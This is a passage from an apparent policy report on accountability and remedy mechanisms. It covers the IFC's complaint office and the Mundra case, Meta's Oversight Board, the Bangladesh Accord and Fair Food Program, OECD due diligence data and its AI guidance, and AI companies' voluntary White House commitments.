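| Eligible | 710 | 37% |
| Review report issued or agreement reached | 495 | 26% |
| Commitments made | 260 | 14% |
| Remedial action taken | 155 | 8% |

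Most complaints end before anyone examines their substance. Of the 495 that led to a report or an agreement, nearly half brought no commitment, and 40 per cent of those that did bring one led to no remedial action. The action taken in the remaining 155 cases includes changes within the bank as well as direct remedies, so the number of communities that received money must be smaller.

Accountability Counsel campaigns for stronger complaint offices, and some rejected complaints were no doubt outside an office's remit. Still, the results are close to those of National Contact Points, where one in eight closed complaints ended in agreement in 2025. The results can also be valuable to the people concerned. One collective of sugarcane workers won a continuing say in how their employer was run, which they had at first thought impossible.

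### The Tata Mundra power station

In 2008 IFC lent $450 million towards a coal-fired power station that Tata Power was building near Mundra, on the coast of Gujarat in India. People who fished there complained to the CAO in 2011 that the plant damaged their fishing grounds and polluted the air and water.

The CAO reported in 2013 that IFC had not properly considered the risks to fishing families, some of whom lived on the shore for only part of the year. It also found that IFC had not made sure its client consulted the families early enough. IFC's management disputed much of the report. IFC paid the families no compensation, and the CAO had no power to order any.

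In 2015 Budha Ismail Jam and other residents sued IFC in Washington, where it has its headquarters. EarthRights International, which had just settled the Porgera claims, represented them. The lower courts dismissed the case, ruling that international organisations had absolute immunity under American law. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to one that they have only the same immunity as foreign governments, which people can sue over some commercial activities.

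IFC had warned that this would lead to a flood of lawsuits and make it harder to finance development. The Supreme Court thought this fear was exaggerated, partly because claimants would still have to show that their case concerned commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States. The Mundra residents lost on that requirement. The trial court found in 2020 that their claim was essentially about what had happened in India, and an appeal court agreed in 2021. In 2022, nearly 11 years after the complaint to the CAO, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time.

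The residents therefore established that courts could sometimes hear cases against IFC, but their own case never went to trial. The CAO's report gave them useful evidence, and the Supreme Court cited its criticisms of IFC's supervision. But because IFC was immune from their suit, no court decided whether those failings entitled anyone to compensation.

### IFC's policy on remedial action

In April 2025, five years after an external review of IFC's accountability system, the boards of IFC and MIGA approved a policy on repairing harm. IFC describes it as a three-year interim approach with four parts: prevention, preparedness, access to remedy and contribution to remedial action. No other development finance institution had set out such a policy.

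The policy mainly emphasizes helping clients and others provide a remedy. IFC/MIGA (2025) explain that paying for remedies directly carries operational, legal and financial risks for them, though the policy does not rule out other options. Accountability Counsel (2025) welcomed the policy's promise to help weaker clients but objected that IFC had not committed to paying even where the CAO finds IFC at fault. The policy also gives no specific guidance on banks and funds that reinvest IFC's money, although they account for more than half of IFC's investments.

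Under this policy, IFC could still have refused to pay the families at Mundra. IFC can reasonably argue that its clients should pay first, because they run the projects and usually profit from them. But a client may be insolvent or unwilling to pay, and IFC has less influence over it once the loan has been paid out. Complainants in these cases need a lender that has promised in advance to contribute.

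The Bank Information Center's *Will IFC's Remedy Framework and Responsible Exit Principles Deliver for Communities?* noted that nobody had yet seen how IFC would change its practice. Campaigners, IFC and others discussed the pilot's first year at a forum in April 2026. The Bretton Woods Project's summary of the forum, *Enabling remedy strategies for the effective implementation of IFC's interim Remedial Action* (2026), still described the policy as a key tool if IFC implements it well. The CAO's *Fourth Compliance Monitoring Omnibus Report* (2026) covers eight cases in which the CAO was monitoring IFC's response to earlier findings.

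### What Meta's Oversight Board can order

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced its Oversight Board in 2018, after scandals over privacy and over its failure to control hate speech during the atrocities against the Rohingya in Myanmar. The Board is a panel of outside experts that reviews the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. It selected its first cases in October 2020.

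Meta must follow the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts and respond publicly within 60 days to its recommendations on rules and procedures, which are not binding. The Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* states that Meta has met both obligations. The Board can therefore have a deleted post restored, which is a form of restitution, and suggest changes to prevent the same mistake. It has no power to compensate someone whose business collapsed when Meta removed her page, or someone attacked by people whom a post incited.

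Very few users who appeal to Meta's Oversight Board get even a ruling. According to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. In 31 of the 65, Meta reversed its decision after the Board selected the case, so the Board published only a short analysis.

The Board's defenders can fairly reply that its role is to choose cases that raise wider problems, not to hear everyone, and that its advice can affect millions of people. In 2025, for example, Meta began letting users avoid a penalty for a first minor offence by completing a short lesson, as the Board had suggested. Nearly three million people started the lesson in three months, and more than 80 per cent of them finished it. After Meta relaxed its restrictions on the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", the Board's researchers found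 that the daily number of posts that used the word and had over 50,000 views rose by 19.5 per cent.

How often Meta follows the Board's advice depends on what counts as following it. In its five-year report, the Board says Meta has implemented 75 per cent of more than 300 recommendations. The annual report, which breaks the results down, gives 74 per cent, but that figure includes recommendations still in progress and work Meta says it was already doing.

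| Status in August 2025 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta carried it out fully | 60 |
| Published information shows that Meta carried it out partly | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done this or already does it, but has published no proof | 47 |
| Meta declined, in some cases after studying feasibility | 46 |
| Meta omitted or reframed it | 26 |

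These categories add up to 315, two fewer than the same report's total of 317. Published information confirms that Meta has fully implemented 19 per cent of all recommendations and at least partly implemented 34 per cent. Some of the others may be well under way, but outsiders have to rely on Meta's own account of them.

After failures during Brazil's 2022 election, the Oversight Board asked Meta to develop a way to measure its efforts to protect elections and to publish the results. Meta told the Board in June 2025 that it had done this, but in October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) complained that the company still had no public measures of how well its enforcement worked. By then Meta had wrongly removed an account of the No Kings protest movement in the United States ahead of the midterm elections, and had restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, who was running for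 re-election.

### Who pays for the Board

Meta pays for the Oversight Board through a trust. It committed $130 million in 2019 and later added $150 million, according to the Board. The payments are irrevocable, so Meta cannot take money back if it dislikes a ruling, but it can decide how much to contribute next time.

Meta used that freedom in 2026. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly, planned further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. Platformer's sources also said that Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board. In May, Meta promised another $13 million to keep the Board running through 2028. This is small compared with its 2024 commitment, which Reuters reports was at least $30 million a year for three years. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight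 Board With Additional Funding*, the Board's co-chair, Carozza, nevertheless presented the money as a renewed commitment and said that Meta would continue to refer difficult cases.

The Board's remit has grown. In Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) announced that the Board would for the first time review how the company disables whole accounts, a common source of complaints. But no other social media company has joined the Board or set up an equivalent, so it still depends on Meta for its money and nearly all its work.

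### What independence changes, and what it leaves to management

People who judge complaints can reach unwelcome conclusions more easily when they are appointed independently. The CAO criticised IFC's handling of Mundra when its head reported to the president of the World Bank Group rather than to IFC's managers. Since 2021 the CAO has reported to the boards of IFC and MIGA, which puts it further from management. At Porgera, Barrick left decisions on individual claims to an outside expert. But the company had already decided which harms the programme would cover and that claimants had to sign a waiver, and judging each claim fairly could not change those terms.

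A protected budget mainly secures the cases already under way. Meta cannot withdraw money from the trust to punish the Oversight Board for a ruling. But it can reduce the Board's influence without defying any rulings by contributing less, which means fewer staff and probably fewer cases.

Publication helps people outside the process. The Mundra residents could take the CAO's findings to court, and anyone can compare the Oversight Board's 75 per cent claim with the Board's own table. At Porgera, women who had settled for 20,000 kina learned from local reports that others might have received ten times as much, and used this to demand more. If the first settlements had been public and the women had kept their legal rights, later claimants would have had a much better idea of what to ask for.

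The value of a published finding that management may ignore therefore depends largely on what others can do with it. A court might award damages, a bank's directors might overrule its managers, or a newspaper might embarrass a company into paying. At Mundra, IFC's immunity ruled out damages, the most powerful of these possibilities.

Meta promised to obey the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, and the Board says it has. Restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing, but changing its rules or automated systems can be expensive, and it agreed only to reply to the Board's recommendations on those. Companies have rarely let outsiders make binding decisions that could cost them a lot of money. Some clothing brands did so in contracts with unions, after more than 1,100 people died when a factory building collapsed in Bangladesh.

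## What did enforceable agreements between buyers and workers achieve?

In May 2013 clothing brands signed a contract called the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Under it, engineers found about 156,000 hazards in nearly 1,800 factories, and by June 2026 inspectors had confirmed repairs to 81 per cent of them. In American farming, the Fair Food Program, which is built on similar contracts, has resolved 73 per cent of its cases within a month. In both schemes, buyers have promised workers' organisations that they will stop buying from suppliers that refuse to change. But no one can make a buyer sign, and garment workers in Bangladesh were still protesting over the minimum wage in late 2026.

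### What the auditors missed

Before the Accord, brands checked their suppliers mainly through social audits, short private inspections of working conditions. Walmart alone commissioned more than 9,800 in 2011, according to GBH's *Factory audits and safety don't always go hand in hand* (2013).

Then three factory disasters occurred within eight months. In September 2012, a fire at Ali Enterprises in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers, who were trapped by bars on the windows and exits. In November, a fire at Tazreen Fashions in Bangladesh killed at least 112. In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building, also in Bangladesh, collapsed and killed 1,134. The Clean Clothes Campaign, a garment workers' rights network, reports that auditing companies had assessed factories at all three sites and declared them safe.

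The audits failed in different ways. Ali Enterprises received SA8000, a certificate for decent working conditions, three weeks before the fire, although it had obvious safety defects and had falsified its fire drill records. At Tazreen, an audit found safety violations, but the report went into a confidential database and nobody followed it up (ISHN, *Audits missed factory hazards 400 workers died*). At Rana Plaza, the certification company TÜV Rheinland had audited one of the factories a few months before the collapse, but nobody had asked it to assess the building's structure. *More for show than safety*, by ECCHR, a human rights group critical of the industry, argues that the auditors also overlooked child labour and forced overtime, which were part of what they had to check.

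The head of one auditing scheme replied that its auditors were not building engineers and that people should not expect too much from a social audit. That is a fair defence for Rana Plaza, but not for Tazreen, where auditors had found the danger and no one had to act on it. Workers could not easily raise such dangers themselves. One Bangladeshi garment worker told reporters that owners decided what workers said to auditors (HuffPost, *Bangladesh Collapse Shows Safety Audit Shortcomings*). Survivors of Rana Plaza said they had noticed cracks in the building but feared losing their jobs if they reported them.

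### What the brands signed

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) is a seven-page contract between clothing companies and unions, led by two global federations, IndustriALL and UNI. The factory owners did not sign it. The companies took on duties to the unions and carried them out by setting conditions for their suppliers. A committee ran the programme, with three union seats, three company seats and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency.

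The committee appointed a safety inspector who could not also work for a brand, factory or union. It could not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports without clear evidence of malfeasance or incompetence. Each report had to reach factory managers, workers' representatives and the brands within two weeks, and the public within six. This rule would have exposed what the auditors found at Tazreen. But the public could not see which brand bought from which factory.

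Brands had to make their suppliers carry out the repairs by fixed deadlines. If a factory closed for repairs, its workers were to keep their jobs and regular income for up to six months. Workers could also refuse, without losing pay, to enter a building they reasonably believed was unsafe, a right that the workers at Rana Plaza had needed. They could complain to the safety inspector in confidence about other dangers.

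The contract also required each brand to make the repairs affordable for its main suppliers, either through the terms it negotiated with them or through other help, such as a loan or direct payment. The brand had to keep up its orders from them for at least two years, as long as the business was commercially viable and the factories met its requirements. Brands also paid for the inspections in proportion to their production in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. If a supplier still refused to take part, the brand had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it.

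If a union thought a brand was breaking these promises, it could take the dispute to the committee, which had 21 days to decide. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the award. An individual worker had no such right, because she was not a party to the contract.

### How many hazards the factories repaired

Inspectors visited 1,106 factories in the first round and found more than 80,000 safety problems, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh Accord reports on factories inspections*. The total grew as more factories joined and inspectors found new hazards on follow-up visits.

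| Date | Factories covered | Hazards found so far | Repairs confirmed by inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 1,696 | about 147,000 | 82% |
| June 2026 | 1,773 | about 156,000 | 81% |

These figures come from the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, which took over the inspections in Bangladesh in 2020. The confirmed share barely changed in five years, though the comparison is rough because the council changed its method in January 2026. Including repairs that factories have reported but inspectors have not yet checked raises the 2026 share to 88 per cent. That still leaves nearly 19,000 hazards that nobody claims to have fixed, according to the council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026).

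Factories fixed hazards much faster when the repairs were cheap and simple than when they were expensive. The RMG Sustainability Council's *RSC Quarterly Aggregate Report June 2021* (2021) shows that inspectors had found lockable or collapsible exit gates at 1,346 factories, and that the problem remained at only 20. This was a major achievement, because locked exits can make even a small fire kill many people. But eight years after the Accord began, inspectors had still not verified a properly installed fire alarm system at 1,241 factories. About 60 per cent of covered factories had missed at least one repair deadline.

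The programme also did not inspect boilers until one exploded at the Multifabs factory in 2017. TÜV Rheinland had inspected that factory too, and its report did not mention the Accord's public findings, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Failing workers by design*. After the explosion, the Accord started a pilot programme for boilers. By June 2026 inspectors had examined 3,128 of them but had confirmed repairs to only 13 per cent of the defects.

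The threat of lost orders was real. By May 2021, 190 factories were barred from supplying the brands for at least 18 months. Another 313 had fixed their problems after receiving warnings. Since 2019, the garment exporters' associations have also agreed to withhold a document that a barred factory needs to export at all. In return, the brands accepted a narrower penalty, under which they had to drop the owner's other factories only if the associations failed to withhold the document within four weeks.

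Workers came to use the complaint channel much more over time. The Accord had resolved just over 90 safety complaints by its fifth year, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh*. Between March and May 2021 alone, workers filed 327 complaints and the council closed 314, though a closed complaint may not have ended in the worker's favour.

### Two arbitrations, two settlements

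In 2016 IndustriALL and UNI began arbitrations against two global fashion brands. They alleged that the brands had neither made suppliers finish repairs by the deadlines nor negotiated terms that allowed the suppliers to pay for the work (IndustriALL, *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*). In September 2017 three arbitrators ruled that they could hear the claims and kept the brands' names confidential. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) records that the arbitrators planned a hearing in The Hague for March 2018, but one brand settled in December 2017 and the other in January 2018.

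IndustriALL reported that in the January settlement, the brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 into a union fund for improving pay and conditions in supply chains. The repair money averages roughly $13,000 per factory. The unions did not publish the sum in the first settlement. The arbitrators closed both cases in July 2018, after the brands met their obligations.

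Both cases settled within about 18 months, much faster than the average complaint to a National Contact Point. But the unions depended on free representation from a large law firm, as IndustriALL acknowledges in *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases*. Because both brands settled, no arbitrator decided how much help with costs the contract requires. The repair money was for preventing accidents, so none of it compensated workers who had already been hurt.

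### From Bangladesh to Pakistan

The Accord nearly lost its binding force in 2021, as the brands' remaining contract neared its end. The global unions announced that they would leave the RMG Sustainability Council, which factory owners, brands and unions govern jointly. They objected that the council had abandoned independent monitoring of the brands, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Later that year brands and unions signed a new contract, the International Accord. The council still carries out the inspections in Bangladesh, but the brands again owe enforceable duties to the unions.

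By September 2026, 300 brands had signed the agreement, the most for any version. They buy from more than 2,000 factories with 3.4 million workers in Bangladesh and Pakistan, according to the International Accord (2026).

The programme in Pakistan began in January 2023, more than ten years after the Karachi fire. Its engineers have inspected over 450 factories and found more than 40,000 risks, but many repairs are at an early stage. By August 2026 only just over 80 factories had a preliminary estimate of the costs. Many workers have used the complaint channel for problems other than unsafe buildings, such as forced overtime, bad drinking water and verbal abuse. In August the programme reported over 345 complaints, of which it had resolved about 65. In September it reported more than 800, without explaining the increase (International Accord, *14 Years Since the Baldia Factory Fire* (2026)).

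### The rival Alliance

Walmart and Gap were not among the Accord's first signatories, as Alford (2013) noted in *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)*. Later in 2013, they and other companies, mostly North American, founded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Like the Accord, the Alliance inspected factories, demanded repairs and gave workers a hotline. But no union was a party to it, so unions could not take member companies to arbitration.

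Brands could get factories inspected without a contract with unions. The two programmes together inspected about 1,700 factories, some 1,100 of them under the Accord. The programmes differed in who could act if a brand later neglected its duties. Anner (2018), in *Binding Power*, credits the Accord's progress to its legal force, the unions' share in running it, and the brands' duty to drop unsafe suppliers. He argues that these features changed how buyers behaved and gave factory owners strong reasons to make repairs.

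The settlements are better evidence of whether he is right than the two programmes' repair rates. At least one brand put $2 million into repairs after unions took it to arbitration, and unions had no equivalent claim against the Alliance's members. Comparing repair rates would not settle the question, because companies chose which programme to join, and some factories supplied members of both and might have made repairs because of either.

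### How the Fair Food Program handles a complaint

The Fair Food Program also grew out of distrust of audits. In 2008 auditors visited tomato farms around Immokalee, Florida, and told a press conference that they had found no slave labour. That same day, workers escaped through a hole they had punched in the roof of a truck where a labour contractor had been locking them at night. Their employment cards showed that they had worked on some of the farms the auditors had visited. This account comes from the *2024 State of the Program Report* (2025) by the Fair Food Standards Council, the program's own monitoring body.

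The program began in 2010 and is based on contracts between the Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organisation, and 14 large food buyers. The buyers pay a small premium, originally a penny per pound of tomatoes, and most of it goes to the workers. The buyers also favour farms in good standing and must stop buying from any farm that the council suspends.

A worker can call the council's investigators at any hour, or complain to the farm, which must tell the council within two days. The investigators establish the facts and try to agree with the farm on what to do. In the 2022–23 season, for example, a supervisor whom several workers had accused of sexual harassment received a final warning and had to apologise publicly. A farm that disagrees with a proposed resolution can go to arbitration, but only one has done so.

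The investigators received more than 4,000 complaints up to September 2024. In 32 per cent of them, they confirmed a breach of the rules and agreed on a resolution. In another 31 per cent, they found no breach but still agreed on some improvement. Workers have recovered about $639,000 in unpaid wages through complaints and received over $50 million through the premium, which they get without having to complain.

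Over the program's life, the council resolved 54 per cent of cases within two weeks and 73 per cent within a month. By 2023–24 those shares had fallen to 43 and 56 per cent. The council says this is because recent complaints are less urgent and it takes longer to agree on a solution when nobody has clearly broken a rule. Rapid growth may also have contributed, since the council audited 81 farms that season, up from 52 the year before.

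### What happens when a farm loses its buyers

A farm is suspended immediately for forced labour or child labour. For most other breaches, it first gets a correction plan, then probation, and is suspended only if it still fails to act. A suspended farm cannot sell to any participating buyer.

The council has suspended farms only eight times in 13 seasons, six of them in the first three, and has put none on probation since 2018. It believes the threat of penalties is now enough to make farms comply. Fewer penalties could also mean more lenient enforcement, but the council's other figures fit its explanation. Farms average 54 out of 100 for compliance when they join and 83 two years later. The council has found one case of forced labour on a participating farm, in 2016, after the grower hired a supervisor who was on the council's banned list.

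These are the program's own figures, but ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, also found experts who said the program had improved conditions. Jon Esformes, who runs Pacific Tomato Growers, told the newsroom that his company had had fewer injuries and labour shortages since it joined. About a tenth of his managers left in the first year.

### Was it the contract or the disaster?

The deaths at Rana Plaza probably explain why so many brands signed when they did. Two days after the collapse, Alford (2013) wrote in *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights* that campaigners had already been pressing retailers for months to accept a binding agreement. More than 40 companies signed within about a month of the collapse, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013).

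But a disaster doesn't always lead to an enforceable agreement, and an agreement doesn't always require one. After the Karachi fire killed over 250 people, it took a decade for Pakistan to get a comparable agreement. The Fair Food Program followed years of slavery prosecutions and consumer campaigns rather than a single catastrophe. Public anger also fades, and it had no obvious part in making a brand whose name was not public pay $2 million almost five years after Rana Plaza. The shock of the disaster helps explain why brands signed, but the contract explains more of what happened later.

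Neither would have achieved much if suppliers had not needed the buyers' business. Florida's tomato growers' association once threatened to fine members $100,000 for cooperating with the Coalition. It dropped the threat after one farm left the association to win business from McDonald's and Taco Bell, and in 2010 over 90 per cent of the state's tomato growers joined the program together. Growers elsewhere have less to gain because nearly all the participating buyers apply the program to only a few crops. It covers about 50 of the country's nearly two million farms, and its recent growth has relied partly on public money, including over $15 million in federal grants to participating farms.

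The Accord also had the advantage that engineers can see a locked exit or test a sprinkler. Sexual harassment and wage theft are harder to inspect, so the Fair Food auditors interview at least half the workers present and rely on the hotline between visits. The approach can therefore reach hidden abuses, but only if victims recognise the abuse and can report it safely. Any similar agreement on AI will need to take this into account.

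### Who pays, and who never signs

Suppliers object mainly to the cost. Under the Accord, brands could choose how to make repairs affordable, and both arbitrations were partly about whether they had done so. A separate fund for factories in need ran out of money after approving applications from just 21. In the United States, small farms may struggle without the labour contractors who recruit, house and pay their workers. Pacific, with annual revenue of over $90 million, already had a personnel department that could take over this work.

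Bangladeshi workers have safer buildings but not much more bargaining power. Anner found that workers registered 228 new unions between mid-2013 and the end of 2014, but that the government then began rejecting more applications. The Accord did not set wages, and in November 2026 the Clean Clothes Campaign was asking every brand that buys from Bangladesh to support workers after protests over the minimum wage (Lawler, *Fashion brands urged to back Bangladesh workers*, 2026).

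Unions also cannot enforce a contract against a company that never signed it. Four brands that buy from Pakistan, including Hugo Boss and LPP, said they would not sign the 2026 renewal there, according to IndustriALL. In the United States, Wendy's and Kroger have stayed out of the Fair Food Program despite years of protests. Wendy's points to its own code of conduct for suppliers, and Kroger says it encourages its suppliers to engage in "responsible labor practices".

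## Do non-binding standards change what companies do, AI developers included?

The supplier code that Wendy's points to is a promise no outsider can enforce. Of the world's 10,000 largest listed companies, 69 per cent have likewise published a commitment to some aspect of responsible conduct, but only 18 per cent report checking their suppliers for social risks, and 10 per cent promise a remedy to people whose rights they harm. AI developers show a similar gap. By the end of 2024, 16 companies had published evidence of only about half of what they had promised the White House. By mid-2026, four leading developers had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached limits the developers had set.

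### How a standard without penalties can work

A voluntary standard mostly affects a company when somebody else acts on it. Publicity is the simplest example. The bank ANZ may have had several reasons for agreeing to pay the displaced Cambodian families, but the families' supporters could at least quote the criticism that a National Contact Point (NCP) had published.

Investors can press companies to adopt a standard. Starting in 2022, a coalition of investors approached 44 large companies, mainly ones that had published no principles for their use of AI. According to the OECD, this helped push 14 more companies to announce principles by 2023, bringing the total to 47 of the 150 companies in the benchmark the investors used. It is unclear whether the companies' products became any safer.

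Governments can favour responsible suppliers when they buy goods and services. Of the 52 governments that adhere to the OECD Guidelines, 32 told the OECD (2026) that their procurement rules take responsible conduct into account. Countries whose due diligence rules apply to public bodies spent over $8 trillion on procurement in 2024. That total includes everything they bought, so it doesn't show how many suppliers changed anything to win a contract.

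Judges can hold a company to what it has published, as the Paris court did when it relied on TotalEnergies' statements about its customers' emissions. A court might likewise use a developer's safety framework as evidence of which dangers the developer knew about and which precautions it thought reasonable.

Parliaments can also turn a standard into law, as they did with due diligence in France, Germany and the European Union. By the OECD's count, 84 per cent of its member countries now have some regulation related to due diligence, though the count includes laws that only require companies to report. Under about half of the due diligence laws in countries that adhere to the Guidelines, companies are expected, directly or indirectly, to provide a remedy or a complaint procedure.

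Voluntary AI commitments have also begun to get firmer. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, rates developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index reports that five developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the EU and the United States approached. If the deadlines prompted this work, the earlier voluntary promises were only part of the reason for it.

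### What the 10,000 largest listed companies report

The OECD's *Responsible Business Outlook 2026* is the first global assessment of how far companies carry out due diligence. The table groups its main figures under the six steps.

| Step | What companies report | Share of companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Policies and management | A commitment on at least one of seven issues | 69% |
| | A senior committee or team on sustainability | 60% |
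| 2. Identifying harm | Human rights criteria for choosing suppliers | 48% |
| | Checks on suppliers for social risks | 18% |
| | Talks with affected people about human rights | 8% |
| 3. Preventing harm | Training for suppliers, or joint work with them | 25% |
| | A social policy for suppliers that also guides the company's own purchasing | 7% |
| 4. Tracking results | Evidence that suppliers' workplaces are getting safer | 3% |
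| 5. Telling outsiders | The company's main human rights risks | 7% |
| | The results of monitoring suppliers | 6% |
| 6. Remedy | A human rights complaint procedure open to outsiders | 17% |
| | A promise to remedy human rights harm the company caused or contributed to | 10% |

The OECD counts the evidence of safer workplaces under prevention, but it is the closest figure to a measure of results.

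A company needs a policy on only one of seven issues to count towards the 69 per cent, so an anti-bribery policy is enough. The issues are human rights in general, child labour, forced labour, freedom of association, greenhouse gas emissions, biodiversity and corruption. The OECD's press release (2026) described these companies as having "policies and management systems in place", which is more than the figure shows. Only 36 per cent have commitments on all the social issues as well as emissions and corruption.

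The low figure for purchasing matters because buyers can cause the problems they tell suppliers to avoid, as the retailer with the late design changes did. The OECD cites a 2023 benchmark in which 93 per cent of large clothing companies included human rights or gender equality in suppliers' contracts, but 27 per cent disclosed evidence of purchasing practices that helped suppliers comply.

### How reliable these figures are

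The OECD used commercial databases instead of inspecting companies. Analysts compile these databases by recording whether a company's public documents mention a given practice. The main database covers about 7,100 of the 10,000 companies, and the OECD counted the rest as having none of the practices.

This greatly changes the headline figure. If about 7,100 companies have data and about 6,900 have a commitment, then nearly every company with data has one. The same correction would raise the share that promises a remedy from 10 to about 14 per cent. The gap between promises and practice therefore remains, but the totals depend heavily on which companies the database covers. Comparisons between countries do too, because the database has information on almost all the American companies but less than half of the Chinese ones.

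Other errors could go in either direction. The analysts may have missed things a company does but doesn't publish, perhaps because its lawyers worry that describing a problem will lead to a lawsuit. They may also have credited some companies with a practice only because a policy document mentioned it.

The OECD suggests that the gap exists partly because writing a policy is easier than changing a supply chain. Some companies may also be at an early stage, and others may have little financial reason to act. Many companies apparently know of harm that they do not expect to pay for. In a sample of 60 farming, mining, clothing and footwear companies, the share that reported significant harm to workers in their value chains was 37 percentage points higher than the share that saw those workers as a financial risk.

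In the United States, 91 per cent of companies have a policy against corruption, but only 44 per cent have a commitment on freedom of association. The OECD thinks anti-corruption policies may be so common because the country has enforced an anti-bribery law for decades.

The Outlook covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether companies would have done the same things without their commitments. The OECD has also begun collecting studies of what particular practices achieve. The evidence is limited, but it suggests that working with suppliers and investing in them improves conditions more consistently than codes of conduct, audits or certificates do. That fits what happened in Bangladesh and Pakistan, where workers died in factories that auditors had approved.

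### The OECD's guidance for AI companies

In February 2026 the OECD applied its six steps to AI in the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The guidance is for three groups of companies, and a company can belong to more than one:

- suppliers of what AI development needs, such as data, code, computing power and money;
- companies that design, build, test, release or operate AI systems;
- companies in any industry that use AI.

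Frontier AI developers are in the second group, for which the OECD gives the most detailed advice. Applied to a company that trains its own models, the steps look like this:

1. Adopt policies that set thresholds for acceptable risk, give the board oversight and let staff report concerns.
2. Keep a register of AI systems, consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, consult people who may be affected, and flag risky sales for closer checks.
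3. Attack the model in tests to find its weaknesses, protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and consider releasing it in stages. If severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, stop developing and deploying the system until the risk is manageable.
4. Monitor the system in use, share information about incidents, and review whether the company's own commitments are working.
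5. Publish the main risks, what tests found, the system's limits and any significant incidents, including attempts to get round its safeguards.
6. Provide a remedy for harm the company caused or contributed to, or cooperate in one.

For the sixth step, the OECD lists the same five kinds of remedy as the UN human rights office, and counts shutting down the system as a guarantee of non-repetition. A company that is only linked to the harm should press its business partner to provide a remedy or cooperate in one.

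The guidance also helps determine when a developer contributes to harm that a customer causes. In one of the OECD's examples, a company sells software that monitors workers and can flag complaints about their employer. A customer previously fined for illegal union busting uses it to identify and dismiss union organisers. The seller has contributed to this harm because the intended use was likely to cause harm, the product lacked sufficient safeguards, and the customer's record made abuse more likely. But if a university obtains the same software for a study and then monitors its own staff without their consent, the seller has not contributed. A developer's responsibility may therefore depend on what it could have known about its customer and which safeguards it built in.

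Remedy gets much less attention in other standards for AI. The OECD matches its first step to provisions in 18 other laws, standards and frameworks, but its last step, remedy, to provisions in only seven. Those seven don't include the EU's AI Act or the G7's code of conduct for AI developers.

The guidance is voluntary, and the OECD warns companies not to treat it as a blueprint for complying with the law. But NCPs can use it when they handle complaints about AI companies. Someone who complains that a developer ignored warnings of misuse can now cite its detailed advice on the subject as well as the general terms of the OECD Guidelines.

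### The dispute over listing risks

The OECD deliberately did not write its own full list of AI risks. It calls this approach "risk-agnostic" and says it will keep the guidance "evergreen" as understanding of AI changes. Other frameworks already list risks, and each company is supposed to identify the ones that matter most in its own case.

In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch calls the omission a serious gap. It had campaigned for two years with unions and other groups for the strongest possible text. The OECD also took comments on the guidance from its trade union advisory committee (TUAC) and from business. OECD Watch wanted the guidance to set out AI's harms to workers, human rights, the environment and competition, with examples. It also objects that the OECD does not single out governments as users of AI, even though repressive ones may misuse it.

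The OECD's reason for omitting a list is sensible, since one written in 2023 would probably have missed some of what AI agents can do now. But the OECD could have labelled a list incomplete, and without one a company can more easily overlook a harm that is inconvenient to examine. The criticism is also a little too sweeping, because the OECD does give examples of high-risk uses from other frameworks, including weapons development, credit scoring, and mental health advice or companionship for children. OECD Watch still recommends that campaigners cite the guidance in complaints, because it covers remedy and the involvement of affected people better than many other AI standards do.

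### What 16 companies promised the White House

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish what their models can and can't do.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues from Brown, Harvard and Stanford universities divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions to make the three groups of promises easier to compare. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

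The average score was about 53 per cent, and no company had evidence of doing everything it had promised. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple scored lowest with 13.

The weakest area was the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 per cent, but that is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks.) The companies averaged 34 per cent on rewards for reporting flaws. There was evidence of sharing non-public information with the government only for OpenAI and Anthropic, and there was not enough evidence that any company supported efforts to help citizens understand AI.

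The highest average, 92 per cent, was for marking sound and images as AI-generated. But half the companies made no models that produce sound or images, so many of them kept this promise without doing anything.

A score of zero means that the researchers found no public proof, so a company may still have kept its promise privately. The companies mostly hadn't promised to publish evidence, and they have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. A positive score can also mislead. Meta received credit for protecting children because it worked with child protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

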